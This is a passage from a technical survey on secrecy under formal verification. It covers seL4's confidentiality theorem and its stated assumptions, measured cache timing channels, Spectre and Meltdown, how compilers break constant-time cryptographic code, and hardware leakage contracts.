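One of their examples has two partitions. Partition 2 can read a page of partition 1's memory, and partition 1 can send notifications to partition 2, so information may flow only from 1 to 2. Suppose partition 2 is running and holds a secret bit, which is 0 in state s and 1 in state t, while partition 1 looks the same in both states. The policy does not let 2 send to 1, so the condition applies even though the secret differs between the two states. It requires that partition 1 still look the same in both cases after the step, whatever system call partition 2 makes.

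The states in this model contain memory, registers and kernel data. They also include a coarse clock, because partitions may know how many timer ticks have passed. One step covers everything a partition does between two ticks. During a long system call, the kernel pauses at certain points to check for interrupts, and in the model each check advances a counter. The number of checks depends on the caller's data, so the counter could have revealed something about that data in the middle of a slice. Since no other partition runs before the next tick, Murray and colleagues merged the intermediate transitions into a single step, which leaves nothing finer than a tick visible in the model.

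### What the kernel had to give up

seL4's original scheduler could not satisfy the theorem, because activity in one partition could affect when another one ran. Murray and colleagues added a scheduler that gives partitions fixed slices of time in a fixed order. Priorities matter only within a partition, and if none of its threads is ready to run, the processor idles until the slice ends. The theorem treats the order as public. A partition may therefore learn that another one has run, but nothing about what it did.

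The theorem also requires every interrupt except the timer's to be disabled, because the kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Device drivers must therefore check their devices repeatedly instead of waiting for an interrupt. According to Murray and colleagues, this is common practice in high-assurance systems.

Work on the proof revealed another channel that nobody on the project had explicitly considered. Programs refer to kernel objects through capabilities, which are unforgeable references with access rights. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so the effect of one partition deleting its capability depends on whether another partition still holds one. The remedy is to copy every capability that crosses a partition boundary into a container that no partition can access, so that no partition's own copy is ever the last. The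 drawback is that communication channels between partitions are permanent.

The work took about 51 person-months. Some of it went into showing that the kernel leaves nothing behind when it switches partitions. On Arm, for example, all threads share one page of memory that holds information about the running thread, and the proof shows that this page contains no remnants of the previous partition.

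Murray and colleagues also described a channel that their theorem does not exclude. The kernel disables interrupts while it handles a system call. If a partition makes a call just before its slice ends, the switch to the next partition has to wait until the kernel finishes the call or reaches a point where it checks for interrupts. A malicious program could make a long call to signal a 1 and no call to signal a 0. The next partition could tell whether it had started late if it had a sufficiently precise clock. The model leaves out this delay, so the switch follows the timer tick in both cases.

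Murray and colleagues proposed two remedies. A system could forbid system calls within partitions, which would greatly shrink the channel, or refuse them near the end of each time slice, using a known upper limit on how long the kernel can take. The second method could close the channel fully but would waste some time in every slice. They implemented neither, because the acceptable loss of speed depends on where the system will be used. They added that timing channels through shared caches and devices "certainly exist" in seL4.

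### The published assumptions

Even within its scope, the theorem applies to a real computer only if the computer behaves like the model. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions this requires.

Some of the assumptions concern code outside the proofs. On Arm, the kernel contains about 340 lines of assembly, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware. About 1,200 more lines of code start the kernel and put it into a consistent initial state. The developers have reviewed both by hand, and they once proved an earlier version of the startup code correct against a detailed specification.

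The proofs hold only if the hardware works as the formal model predicts, runs within its operating conditions and has not been tampered with. If a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, the model's predictions no longer apply.

The proofs abstract away the management of caches and address translation. They assume that the assembly routines for these tasks are correct and that the tasks don't affect the kernel's behavior. If the kernel took a page away from a program but failed to remove the old translation from the TLB, the program might still be able to use the page, even though the model would show that it had lost access.

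The developers also assume that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, although the kernel itself uses virtual memory. They proved conditions on the kernel that are meant to justify this assumption, but the proof checker cannot verify that these conditions are sufficient. The Foundation acknowledges on its page that readers have to trust the developers on this point.

Many devices, such as network cards, can read and write memory directly, bypassing the processor's permission checks. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or do not misbehave, for example by overwriting the kernel. In practice, someone has to verify the drivers that control them. The 2013 theorem assumes that direct memory access is disabled.

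The last assumption, which applies only to confidentiality, is that the hardware model captures all relevant information channels. The Foundation comments, "We know this not to be the case."

The theorem is about pairs of runs of a mathematical model, and it does not depend on the assumption published with it, which is known to be false. The model does not include cache contents, so its states cannot differ in them, and a cache channel found in a real processor is not a counterexample. The assumption is needed only to conclude from the theorem that a real machine leaks nothing. Without it, the conclusion covers only the channels that the model can represent. According to the Foundation, these include all storage channels inside the kernel and exclude timing channels.

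A misbehaving network card would do more damage than a timing channel, because it could overwrite the kernel's code or data, and then none of the proofs would describe the running system. With a timing channel, the kernel still computes correct results and protects registers and memory, but secrets can leak in a way that the model doesn't include.

Storage channels can also fall outside the model. Murray and colleagues consider a port of seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads. If the programmers forgot to clear these registers when switching partitions, one partition could leave a message there for the next. This would be an ordinary storage channel, but the proof might still succeed because the model would not include the registers.

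### Measuring what the theorem leaves out

The proofs don't cover timing, so seL4's developers had to measure it. For *The Last Mile* (2014), Cock, Ge and colleagues collected about 2,000 hours of observations on six processors released between 2005 and 2012, five Arm designs and one from Intel.

Cock and colleagues' main experiment resembled prime-and-probe and used two programs that shared a processor core but no memory. In each round, the sender displaced a chosen number of cache lines, and the receiver then counted how many of its own lines it could touch before its time slice ended. The receiver needed no clock other than seL4's regular switching between threads, usually every millisecond. Cock and colleagues estimated how likely each count was for each number the sender chose, and calculated how much information got through. On the Samsung Exynos4412, each round conveyed about 7 bits,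 at 333 rounds per second.

They then tried two countermeasures. With instruction-based scheduling, the kernel ends a slice after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so the receiver should always get equally far. This helps only if the receiver has no other clock. With cache coloring, the kernel gives the two programs memory pages that map to separate parts of the second-level cache. The first-level cache is too small to divide in this way, so the kernel flushes it at each switch. These are the leakage rates in bits per second:

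| Processor | Released | No countermeasure | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache coloring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31 | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Intel E6550 | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| DM3730 | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358 | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| iMX.6 | 2011 | 2,100 | Not measured | 12 |
| Exynos4412 | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

Random variation can look like a weak channel, so Cock and colleagues calculated the highest rate that chance alone could plausibly produce in each setup. The 9.5 bits per second on the Intel processor is within that limit, but all the rates measured with cache coloring are above it.

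Both countermeasures worked better on simple processors than on complex ones, and Cock and colleagues concluded that newer hardware was making the channels harder to close. In their data, however, complexity seems to matter more than age, since the 2007 Intel chip leaked the most under cache coloring.

Cock and colleagues could partly explain the failures. On the Exynos4412, the interrupt that should end a slice after 100,000 instructions arrived late, apparently because the processor waited for a pause in its work. The delay was about 120 cycles if the sender had not evicted the receiver's data from the cache, and about 40 when the receiver had many cache misses, so the sender could influence how far the receiver got. Under cache coloring, part of the leak came from the TLB, which the two programs still shared. Flushing the TLB as well reduced the rate from 27 to 25 bits per second. They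 ruled out the branch predictor but did not find the source of the remaining leak. At 25 bits per second, a 1,024-bit key would take a little over 40 seconds to leak.

They also found a channel that nobody had described before. Arm processors have a counter for elapsed cycles, but it seemed to miss one whenever the processor mispredicted a branch. A program could therefore send information by causing mispredictions, at 1,100 bits per second on the AM3358, even with the cache divided. An operating system can close this channel by giving each program a virtual counter.

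Another experiment tested Lucky 13, a network attack on the encryption library OpenSSL. The attacker intercepts an encrypted packet, alters it and sends it to the server, which takes slightly longer to reject some packets than others. Cock and colleagues could tell two such packets apart almost every time from a neighboring machine. A single attempt from Oregon, 12,000 kilometers from the server in Sydney, still succeeded about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenSSL had already released a version meant to run in constant time, but it reduced the success rate from the neighboring machine only to 62%. Using seL4's scheduler to hold every reply until a set time reduced that rate to 57%, with less delay than OpenSSL's fix.

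The cache figures are for a covert channel, and a side channel might carry much less. But the experiments covered only a few channels, and no finite number of observations can rule out a channel too slow for the measurements to detect.

### Meltdown and Spectre on seL4

seL4's developers knew about this kind of leak before Meltdown became public. In late December 2017, only days earlier, one of them, Adrian (2017), wrote on the project's mailing list that programs could learn about each other by probing microarchitectural state. He called the problem known and currently unsolvable, at least without prohibitive costs. Transient execution made it considerably worse. In a statement on the two attacks, Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis*, the developers acknowledged that Meltdown affected seL4, that a program could use Spectre against the kernel, and that programs running on seL4 could use Spectre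 against each other.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) describes the Meltdown defense that followed in April for 64-bit x86. It resembles the KAISER patch for Linux, and users can turn it off on processors that don't need it. Trustworthy Systems expected it to slow seL4 more than larger kernels, because a microkernel leaves more work to separate programs and so has to switch between address spaces more often.

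The release protected the kernel on x86 from Spectre by default but did not stop programs from using Spectre against each other. To prevent those attacks, users could choose to have the kernel block or flush certain predictions whenever it switched between programs, which Trustworthy Systems said had a very high overhead. These options do not help against Spectre's first variant, so each program's developers have to add barriers themselves.

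Verification may have unintentionally left fewer targets in seL4 for Spectre's second variant, which exploits indirect jumps. These jumps typically come from function pointers, which hold the addresses of functions, and seL4's developers had avoided function pointers to make the code easier to reason about. At the time of the statement, Trustworthy Systems was still investigating whether the kernel was less exposed as a result.

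Neither attack contradicted the 2013 theorem. Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors, for which seL4 has no confidentiality proof. Such a proof would not have prevented the attack if its model had left out caches and transient instructions. Asked about these vulnerabilities, Gernot Heiser (2020) said that verification "has to assume sane behaviour of the hardware". His group was already working on a systematic defense against timing channels, which he preferred to a new workaround for each published attack.

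### What "verified" means to a user

People who read that seL4 is verified may not know about these limits. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that a Google search found more than 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". It compares a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which customers often discover only after a disaster. Toby Murray was also the first author of the 2013 theorem, so this criticism comes from inside the field. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to teach it.

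Users can also mistakenly believe that their kernel is verified. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warned that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily verified. In November 2025, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* disclosed a defect that let some programs crash the kernel. The defect had been present since version 4.0.0, but only in unverified configurations that use Intel's support for virtual machines.

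The developers' main reply is that with a proof, a security reviewer knows where to look. In a 2009 passage that Murray and van Oorschot quote, Gerwin Klein, one of the kernel's principal verifiers, wrote that the proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation", which he called a big deal but not an absolute guarantee. The Foundation similarly argues that an exhaustive list of assumptions replaces many thousands of lines of code with a few small, easily understood pieces.

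This argument works well for most of the list, because a reviewer can read 340 lines of assembly, check that direct memory access is off and compare a configuration with the published table. The argument is much weaker for the assumption about information channels, because a reviewer would need to know every way in which the processor's hidden state can affect what a program observes, and manufacturers do not publish that. Cock and colleagues had full access to the kernel's source code and to the processor they were testing, but could not find where the last 25 bits per second came from.

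## Why correctness proofs and compilers do not preserve secrecy

seL4's confidentiality theorem holds for the C code only because the researchers picked a definition of confidentiality that refinement preserves. In general, a program can correctly implement a specification that leaks nothing and still leak. This can happen if the specification leaves a choice open and the program uses a secret to make it. It can also happen if an attacker can observe something about the program, such as which branches it takes, that the specification doesn't describe.

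### A random number that reveals a secret

Buckley and colleagues illustrate the danger of open choices with a function that should generate random numbers. Any program may call the function, and its specification requires only that it return an integer. An implementation that returns the value of a secret integer variable therefore satisfies the specification.

With a single bit in place of an integer, one can list all the runs. Let h be a secret bit and out the bit that the function returns, and write each run as the pair (h, out):

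| System | Runs | Possible outputs if h = 0 | Possible outputs if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: return any bit | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Program that always returns 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Program that returns h | (0,0), (1,1) | 0 | 1 |

The specification allows either output for either value of the secret h, so a caller cannot rule out either value from the output alone. A program that always returns 0 and a program that returns h both refine this specification, because their runs are subsets of its runs, but only the second reveals h.

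Many of the properties that engineers prove do not have this problem. Let B(A) be the set of runs of a specification A, and B(C) the set of runs of an implementation C. Anyone can check a requirement such as "the output is 0 or 1" by looking at one run at a time, so a set P of acceptable runs can represent it. A system meets the requirement if all its runs are in P. Refinement then preserves it:

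```
B(C) ⊆ B(A)   and   B(A) ⊆ P   imply   B(C) ⊆ P
```

A specification with open choices can have several runs for each secret. One way to define noninterference for such a system is to require that every run with one secret has a matching run with the other secret, meaning one that looks the same to the observer. In the specification, the run (1,0), with secret 1 and output 0, matches (0,0). The program that returns h has no run (1,0), so nothing matches (0,0). Refinement allows an implementation to drop runs, including ones like (1,0) that secrecy depends on.

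### Hyperproperties and the refinement paradox

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) gives a general account of such requirements. It defines an ordinary property as a set of runs and a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs. Checking whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty therefore requires considering all its runs together. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and so is a limit on a service's average response time. Suppose the average must not exceed 3 seconds, and a specification allows two runs, one that responds after 1 second and one that responds after 5. The specification meets the limit, but an implementation that always takes 5 seconds refines the specification and exceeds the limit.

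Refinement preserves a hyperproperty if every subset of an acceptable set of runs is also acceptable. A stricter version of noninterference meets this condition because it requires any two runs with the same public inputs to look the same, whatever their secrets. If an implementation drops some runs, the remaining ones still look the same. The random-bit specification itself fails this requirement because its runs (0,0) and (1,1) look different. A fair coin toss unrelated to the secret also fails, so the requirement excludes some safe systems.

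Jacob's *On the Derivation of Secure Components* (1989) showed that refining a secure specification can produce an insecure system, which later authors called the refinement paradox. McLean (1994) noted that many definitions of secrecy do not describe sets of runs, so the standard theory for ordinary properties does not cover them. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* (2006) still lets a specification leave choices open, but changes the definition of refinement so that an implementation must leave an observer at least as ignorant of hidden values as the specification does. A program that returns the secret then no longer refines the specification "return any integer".

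For seL4, the researchers instead removed the observable nondeterminism from the specification. If a specification has exactly one run for each starting state, an implementation has no alternatives to drop. Comparing two runs of the specification is then enough to establish secrecy for the implementation, at least for the quantities that both the specification and the implementation describe. Murray and colleagues estimate that proving confidentiality for the specification took about a tenth of the effort a direct proof for the C code would have taken.

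The drawback is that a deterministic specification has to settle every choice an observer could notice. If a specification lets a memory allocator return any free block, for example, developers can improve the allocator without changing the specification. A deterministic specification has to say which block the allocator returns, so developers who later want to choose blocks differently have to revise the specification and at least some of the proofs.

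This repair also requires the specification to include all the information the choices depend on. Buckley and colleagues explain that this is impossible for timing, because the specification would have to fix the exact sequence of memory accesses, which depends on unpublished details of the hardware. They expect that even with those details, a complete model would be far too complex for formal reasoning. Their method for seL4 therefore uses a set of addresses a program might touch, with no assumption about their order.

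### Constant-time code

Deterministic specifications do not help against an attacker who can observe more of the implementation than the specification describes. Developers of cryptographic code, for example, often try to hide secrets from attackers who can observe branches and memory accesses.

One common way to compute a power xᵏ goes through the bits of the exponent k from left to right. For each bit, the program squares its intermediate result, and if the bit is 1, it also multiplies the result by x. With k = 11, which is 1011 in binary, the program performs these steps:

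```
square, multiply | square | square, multiply | square, multiply
       1         |   0    |        1         |        1
```

In RSA, a widely used encryption and signature scheme, k can be the private key. An attacker who can distinguish squarings from multiplications can read the key from their sequence.

Constant-time code follows three rules to prevent such leaks:

1. A secret never decides which way a branch goes.
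2. A secret never determines a memory address.
3. A secret is never an operand of an instruction whose duration depends on its operands.

The name is slightly misleading, because the running time may still depend on public data such as message length. *Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025) presents the third rule as an additional requirement that developers often consider. Division and multiplication are the usual concerns, but *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz) also reports operand-dependent times for shift instructions on an Intel i9-12900K.

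To avoid a branch, a constant-time program computes both possible results and selects one with a mask, a number whose bits are all 1 or all 0:

```
mask   = all ones if the secret bit is 1, all zeros if it is 0
result = (x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)
```

If the secret bit is 1, the first half yields x and the second half yields 0, so the result is x. If the bit is 0, the result is y. The program performs the same operations either way. For a table lookup, it reads every entry and uses masks to discard all but the one it needs.

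### How compilers bring the leaks back

A compiler may replace any piece of code with another that produces the same results. The masked selection produces the same results as an ordinary if-statement, so a correct compiler may turn one into the other. GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, take speed into account when choosing between the two versions. According to Geimer and Maurice, neither compiler lets programmers mark data as secret.

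Part of the code for Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, uses a mask to turn each bit of a secret message into the number 0 or 1665. *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, a proposal to LLVM's developers, reproduces the machine code that LLVM's C compiler, Clang, generated from this code. The machine code tests the bit and, if it is 0, jumps past the instruction that loads 1665. It produces the correct numbers, but its branches reveal the message bit by bit.

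*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) describes how a correct compiler optimization can still break a program's security. In a well-known case, a program overwrites a password with zeros when it no longer needs it. Since the program never reads the zeros, the compiler may treat the write as useless and delete it, which leaves the password in memory. A compiler with a correctness proof may also do this, because the proof does not model an attacker who later inspects that memory.

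Geimer and Maurice traced several timing leaks to individual optimizations. One was in the RSA code of BearSSL, a cryptographic library written in constant-time style. The code reads from a table with masks, as described above. Three optimizations in LLVM 18 could each turn the masked read into a branch:

| Optimization | Effect on the table lookup |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic simplification | Replaces the mask with a "select" operation, which does not leak yet |
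| Loop unswitching | Turns the selection into a branch that can skip an entire inner loop |
| Vectorization, if loop unswitching is off | Processes several numbers at once and makes the selection with a branch |
| Conversion of conditional moves, if the previous two are off | Replaces a branch-free instruction with a branch, which may save a memory read |

The machine code was constant-time only after Geimer and Maurice turned off the last three. Optimizations can also cancel each other's effects. In BearSSL's code for elliptic-curve signatures, unrolling a loop caused a later optimization to restore the original masks. GCC simplified masks less aggressively, and in these tests it added leaks only to code that used C's conditional operator, a short form of the if-statement.

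### How often it happens

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured such leaks in eight cryptographic libraries, which they compiled for six processor architectures using GCC versions 5 to 13, LLVM versions 5 to 18 and up to seven optimization levels. They ran each program in an emulator with different secret keys and compared the branches it took and the addresses it accessed. They held all other inputs fixed, so any difference had to come from the key.

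Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled successfully, 429 contained at least one secret-dependent branch and 368 at least one secret-dependent memory access attributed to the compiler. The problems affected five of the eight libraries: BearSSL, BoringSSL, Botan, HACL\* and libsodium. They were more common on MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86 than on the 64-bit x86 and Arm processors found in most computers and phones.

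These counts may include some leaks that were already in the source code, because Schneider and colleagues relied partly on a hand-made list to remove them. They also ran each test only eight times, did not look for instructions with variable timing, and could have missed leaks that appear only for rare keys, so the counts may instead be too low. They did not try to determine which leaks an attacker could exploit.

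HACL\*'s developers had formally verified that its source code contains no such leaks. One of its functions uses a mask to choose between two numbers. LLVM versions 13 to 15 replaced the mask with branches on RISC-V and 32-bit x86. On 32-bit Arm and MIPS, LLVM 14 and 15, when set to minimize program size, produced code that used the secret to compute the address of the chosen number. The proof still held for the source code but did not apply to the machine code that users would run.

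Turning off optimization reduced the number of leaks but did not eliminate them. Botan adds large numbers in two halves and carries any 1 from the lower half to the upper half. On MIPS and 32-bit x86, GCC inserted a branch that skipped the addition when the carry was 0, even with optimization off. Schneider and colleagues found that harmless-looking edits, such as moving a mask computation into its own function, could introduce a leak into code that had compiled safely. They knew of no way to tell from the source code alone whether a masking pattern was safe.

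Gerlach and colleagues found violations in 1,845 of 12,917 tests across several compilers and libraries. Many of the tested programs already used secret-dependent table lookups in their source code, so this figure is not a rate of compiler errors. Their tests of small building blocks are more informative about compilers. Of the samples that looked constant-time in C, 33% produced machine code that leaked. Compilation also removed the leaks from 56% of the samples with leaky source code. Their results supported BearSSL's claims, but they tested ciphers and hash functions, while Schneider and colleagues found leaks in its RSA and elliptic-curve code.

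Compilers can also undo protections against attackers who measure power consumption. A program can split a secret bit b into two random-looking bits, b₀ and b₁, such that b₀ XOR b₁ = b, and process them separately so that b itself never appears. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) reports that GCC rearranged such code and created an instruction that computed b₀ XOR b₁. The compiler had a good reason to do so. By ordinary algebra,

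```
(a AND b₀) XOR (a AND b₁)  =  a AND (b₀ XOR b₁)
```

and the right-hand side needs one operation fewer. The developers then wrote that part in assembly language and inspected the finished program again.

### Working around the compiler

Hand-written assembly gives developers close control over the instructions, but they have to write and check it separately for each architecture. Geimer and Maurice tried keeping the C code and switching off the optimizations that caused leaks. This removed every compiler-introduced leak that their tool had found in their constant-time test programs. With LLVM, BearSSL ran 3.3% slower on average and Mbed TLS, another library, less than 1% slower, but the results varied so much that neither difference was significant. The method doesn't guarantee that the code is free of leaks, because another optimization or a future compiler version could introduce the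 same ones.

*Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a more direct remedy from the security company Trail of Bits. A programmer would write the selection with a built-in function that LLVM's optimizations must not alter. LLVM's *[ConstantTime][Clang] Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026) shows that this function was still under review for Clang in May 2026. The only failure among tens of thousands of automated tests was in the test for the new function.

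Because compilation can break constant-time code, Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* that it is often necessary to analyze the binary directly. They did this for new digital signature schemes submitted to the US standards institute NIST. Analyzing the binary removes the need to know how the compiler changed the source code, but developers have to repeat the analysis for every compiler, setting and architecture they support. An analysis that relies on sample runs, as the tests by Schneider and colleagues did, can find leaks but cannot prove that none remain.

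### Compilers with a proof about leakage

A more thorough solution is to prove that the compiler never adds leaks. An ordinary correctness theorem for a compiler compares the results of the source program with those of the machine code. To also preserve constant time, researchers need a second theorem about what each of the two reveals. Let Leak(P, σ) be the list of branch directions and memory addresses that an attacker sees when program P runs from state σ, and let P′ be the compiled program. Then for any two starting states σ and σ′ with the same public data:

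```
if    Leak(P, σ)   =  Leak(P, σ′)
then  Leak(P′, σ)  =  Leak(P′, σ′)
```

One way to prove that a compiler preserves constant time is to show that anyone who knows the source program's leakage could calculate the compiled program's leakage without knowing the secret. Suppose an optimization deletes a memory read that the program doesn't need. The new list of addresses is the old one with an entry missing, so the optimization is safe. If an optimization turns a mask into a branch, the new list depends on the secret bit but the old one doesn't, so nobody could calculate the new list from the old one, and the proof fails. The compiler's developers then have to remove or restrict that optimization. If each of the compiler's passes preserves constant time, the whole compiler does too.

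CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2019) modified it and proved that the new version also preserves constant time. Jasmin is a programming language for fast cryptographic code, and its developers proved that its compiler is correct and preserves constant time. Geimer and Maurice report that projects rarely use such compilers, because they support fewer architectures and produce slower code than GCC and LLVM, and because developers must rewrite their libraries to use a special language like Jasmin.

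*FreeSBee* (2026) instead adds a step to CompCert that removes secret-dependent timing from programs that were not already constant-time. It checks the result by measuring encryption code and analyzing the binary's timing. It mainly considers branches and, to some extent, caches, and acknowledges that individual instructions may still take longer for some operands than for others.

The theorems also depend on what the researchers include in Leak. If Leak contains only branches and addresses, the theorems do not cover leaks through instructions with variable timing, such as a multiplication that finishes early when an operand is zero. Some processors have other optimizations that break the assumptions behind constant-time code.

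Spectre can expose secrets even if a program obeys all three rules in normal execution. Researchers call a program speculative constant-time if it also avoids such leaks on mispredicted paths. LLVM's speculative load hardening makes the program track whether the processor has mispredicted a branch and use this information to prevent leaks.

Protecting every memory read in this way slows programs down, and many reads don't need it. Work on Jasmin therefore distinguishes values that are always public, values that are always secret, and values that are normally public but may be secret after a misprediction, so that a compiler can protect only the reads that need it. *VellSSLH* (2026) brings this method to C programs through LLVM's intermediate representation, the form in which LLVM optimizes code before producing machine code. The project added 337,040 lines of code and proofs in the proof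 assistant Rocq. It is designed to protect against the first variant of Spectre, so the other variants need separate defenses.

### What carries over from a specification

Refinement reliably preserves requirements that one can check on single runs and that mention only quantities in the specification. The basic form of seL4's integrity theorem states such a requirement, so the correctness proof extends it to the C code.

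Preserving secrecy requires stronger conditions than preserving correctness. For the quantities that the specification describes, secrecy carries over to the implementation if the specification is deterministic, or if secrecy is defined to require that all runs with the same public data look alike. If the definition only requires that matching runs exist, preserving secrecy requires a stricter form of refinement, such as Morgan's.

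If the attacker can also observe branches and addresses, researchers have to model these observations in both the source and the compiled code, and prove that each translation step preserves secrecy. A user who compiles HACL\* with LLVM has a proof for the source code but not for the compiler. Jasmin's theorems cover compilation for leakage through branches and addresses, but secrecy still depends on the processor revealing no more than the proof assumes.

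## Adding leakage to the specification of a processor

Jasmin's compiler theorems assume that a processor reveals only branches and memory addresses. Programmers who write constant-time code often make a similar assumption without stating it. A leakage contract makes such assumptions explicit by adding to the ISA a list of the information that each instruction may reveal when executed. Programmers can then check their code against the contract, and hardware designers can check their processors, without studying each other's work.

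*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposed such contracts as a way to divide the responsibility for preventing side channels. The less information a contract allows a processor to leak, the more of the work falls to hardware designers rather than programmers.

### Observations and traces

Reineke assembles contracts from small parts that he calls atoms. An atom has a condition that determines which instructions it applies to, and a function that determines what those instructions expose. For his instruction set with `li` and `div`, he gives three examples:

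| Atom | Applies to | Exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | `li` | The fixed value that the instruction loads |
| A₂ | `div` | The dividend |
| A₃ | `div` | The divisor |

A contract is a set of atoms. To find out what a program exposes, one executes it on the ISA, one instruction at a time, and records the output of every atom that applies. Each output is a contract observation, and the whole sequence is the contract trace. Under a contract with all three atoms, a program that divides 6 by 7 has this trace:

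```
li  R1, 6           exposes 6
li  R2, 7           exposes 7
div R3, R1, R2      exposes 6 and 7
```

The trace contains no cycle counts or cache contents, so anyone who has the ISA and the contract can compute it. The attacker trace is the corresponding hardware record of what the attacker model ATK yields in each cycle while the processor runs the program.

### When a processor satisfies a contract

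A processor satisfies a contract if an attacker who watches the hardware learns no more than the contract exposes. Let LC be the function that turns a run on the ISA into its contract trace. Then for any two states σ and σ′ with the same hidden hardware state:

```
if    LC(ISA*(σ_ARCH))  =  LC(ISA*(σ′_ARCH))
then  ATK(IMPL*(σ))     =  ATK(IMPL*(σ′))
```

Reineke calls a contract sound for a processor if any two runs with the same contract trace look the same to the attacker. The condition covers all programs, because the program is part of the state. It also doesn't refer to caches, predictors or any other cause of leakage, so a component that nobody has thought of violates the contract just as a cache would, provided that ATK includes its effects.

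On the processor that divides faster when the divisor is 0 or 1, a contract with only A₁ and A₂ is unsound if the attacker sees when instructions retire. If R1 holds 0 and R2 holds either 0 or 42, the division exposes the dividend 0 both times, but it retires much earlier when R2 holds 0. A contract with only A₃ is sound, because only the divisor affects the timing. However, it exposes more than the attacker can learn, since the divisors 5 and 7 produce different contract traces but take equally long. Reineke therefore replaces A₃ with an atom that exposes only whether the divisor is one of the two values that speed up division.

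| What a division exposes | Sound? | Consequence for programmers |
|---|---|---|
| The dividend | No | Code that leaks its divisor can pass the check |
| The divisor | Yes | A secret may never influence a divisor |
| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Yes | A secret may influence a divisor if it is always 2 or more |

One contract is stronger than another if it exposes less, and a processor that satisfies a contract also satisfies every weaker one. The strongest contract exposes nothing, and only an ideal processor without side channels satisfies it. Every processor satisfies the weakest contract, which exposes the complete visible state, but no program can use a secret safely under that contract.

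### From secure programs to secure systems

A program is secure under a contract if secrets never affect its contract trace. More precisely, any two starting states that contain the program and differ only in secret data must have the same trace. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that this security carries over to the hardware:

```
if    a program is secure under a contract
and   a processor satisfies that contract
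then  the program is noninterferent on that processor
```

The proof compares two starting states that differ only in a secret. Their contract traces are equal because the program is secure under the contract. Because the processor satisfies the contract, equal contract traces imply equal attacker traces.

Reineke applies this result to a program that loads 7 into R2 and then divides R1 by R2. Under the contract with A₃, the program always exposes 7, so R1 may hold a secret. Without the load, the program is secure only if the content of R2 is public.

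### Hardware that leaks more than the software assumes

Software developers can check that a program is secure under a contract, but they usually can't check that a processor satisfies the contract. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) gives multiplication as an example. HACL\*'s proof assumes that multiplying two integers takes constant time, but on some Arm and older x86 platforms the time depends on their values. OpenSSL shipped cryptographic code that counted as secure under a leakage model that ignored variable-time arithmetic.

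Such processors do not satisfy the contract that HACL\*'s model implies. A sound contract for them would have to expose something about the operands of multiplications, and code that multiplies secret numbers might not be secure under that contract.

Processors can also leak values that a program never uses as addresses or as operands of variable-time instructions. Some Apple processors have a data-dependent prefetcher, which examines data on its way into the cache. If a value looks like an address, the prefetcher loads the data at that address before any program accesses it. In 2024, Boru Chen and colleagues exploited this in an attack named GoFetch. They chose inputs for a cryptographic program so that an intermediate result would look like an address only if their guess about part of the key was right, then used cache timing to detect whether the prefetcher had loaded data from that address.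 On Apple's M1, they extracted keys from several constant-time implementations, including OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

GoFetch attacked programs that followed the rules for constant-time code, and it did not need a mispredicted branch. The programs' contract traces were the same for different keys, because the usual contract exposes only the addresses that a program actually uses. A sound contract for a processor with the prefetcher that GoFetch exploited would also have to expose data values, and few cryptographic programs could be secure under that contract.

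### Contracts for speculative execution

Spectre showed that most fast processors violate the constant-time contract. The contract trace of the program with the bounds check does not depend on the secret byte beyond the array, but the transient reads make the cache state depend on it.

To describe such processors, Guarnieri and colleagues let a contract cover mispredicted paths as well as the path the program takes according to the ISA. They compared several contracts using mathematical models of processors. Some models included proposed hardware defenses, which delay either all loads the processor might still cancel or only operations that depend on speculatively loaded data.

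| Paths covered | What the contract exposes | Modeled processors that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal path | Control flow and memory addresses | A simple in-order processor without speculation |
| Normal and mispredicted paths | Control flow and memory addresses | Out-of-order processors, with or without the defenses |
| Normal path | Control flow, memory addresses and all loaded values | Out-of-order processors with the defenses |

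The contract in the second row makes programmers responsible for preventing Spectre. Its trace includes the transient reads, so the program with the bounds check is insecure until someone adds a barrier or otherwise keeps the secret out of the trace.

The third contract exposes every value that a program loads, but it still protects data that the processor loads only transiently. A browser needs this protection when it runs an untrusted script. On a processor that satisfies this contract, ordinary bounds checks are enough to stop the script from reading other memory.

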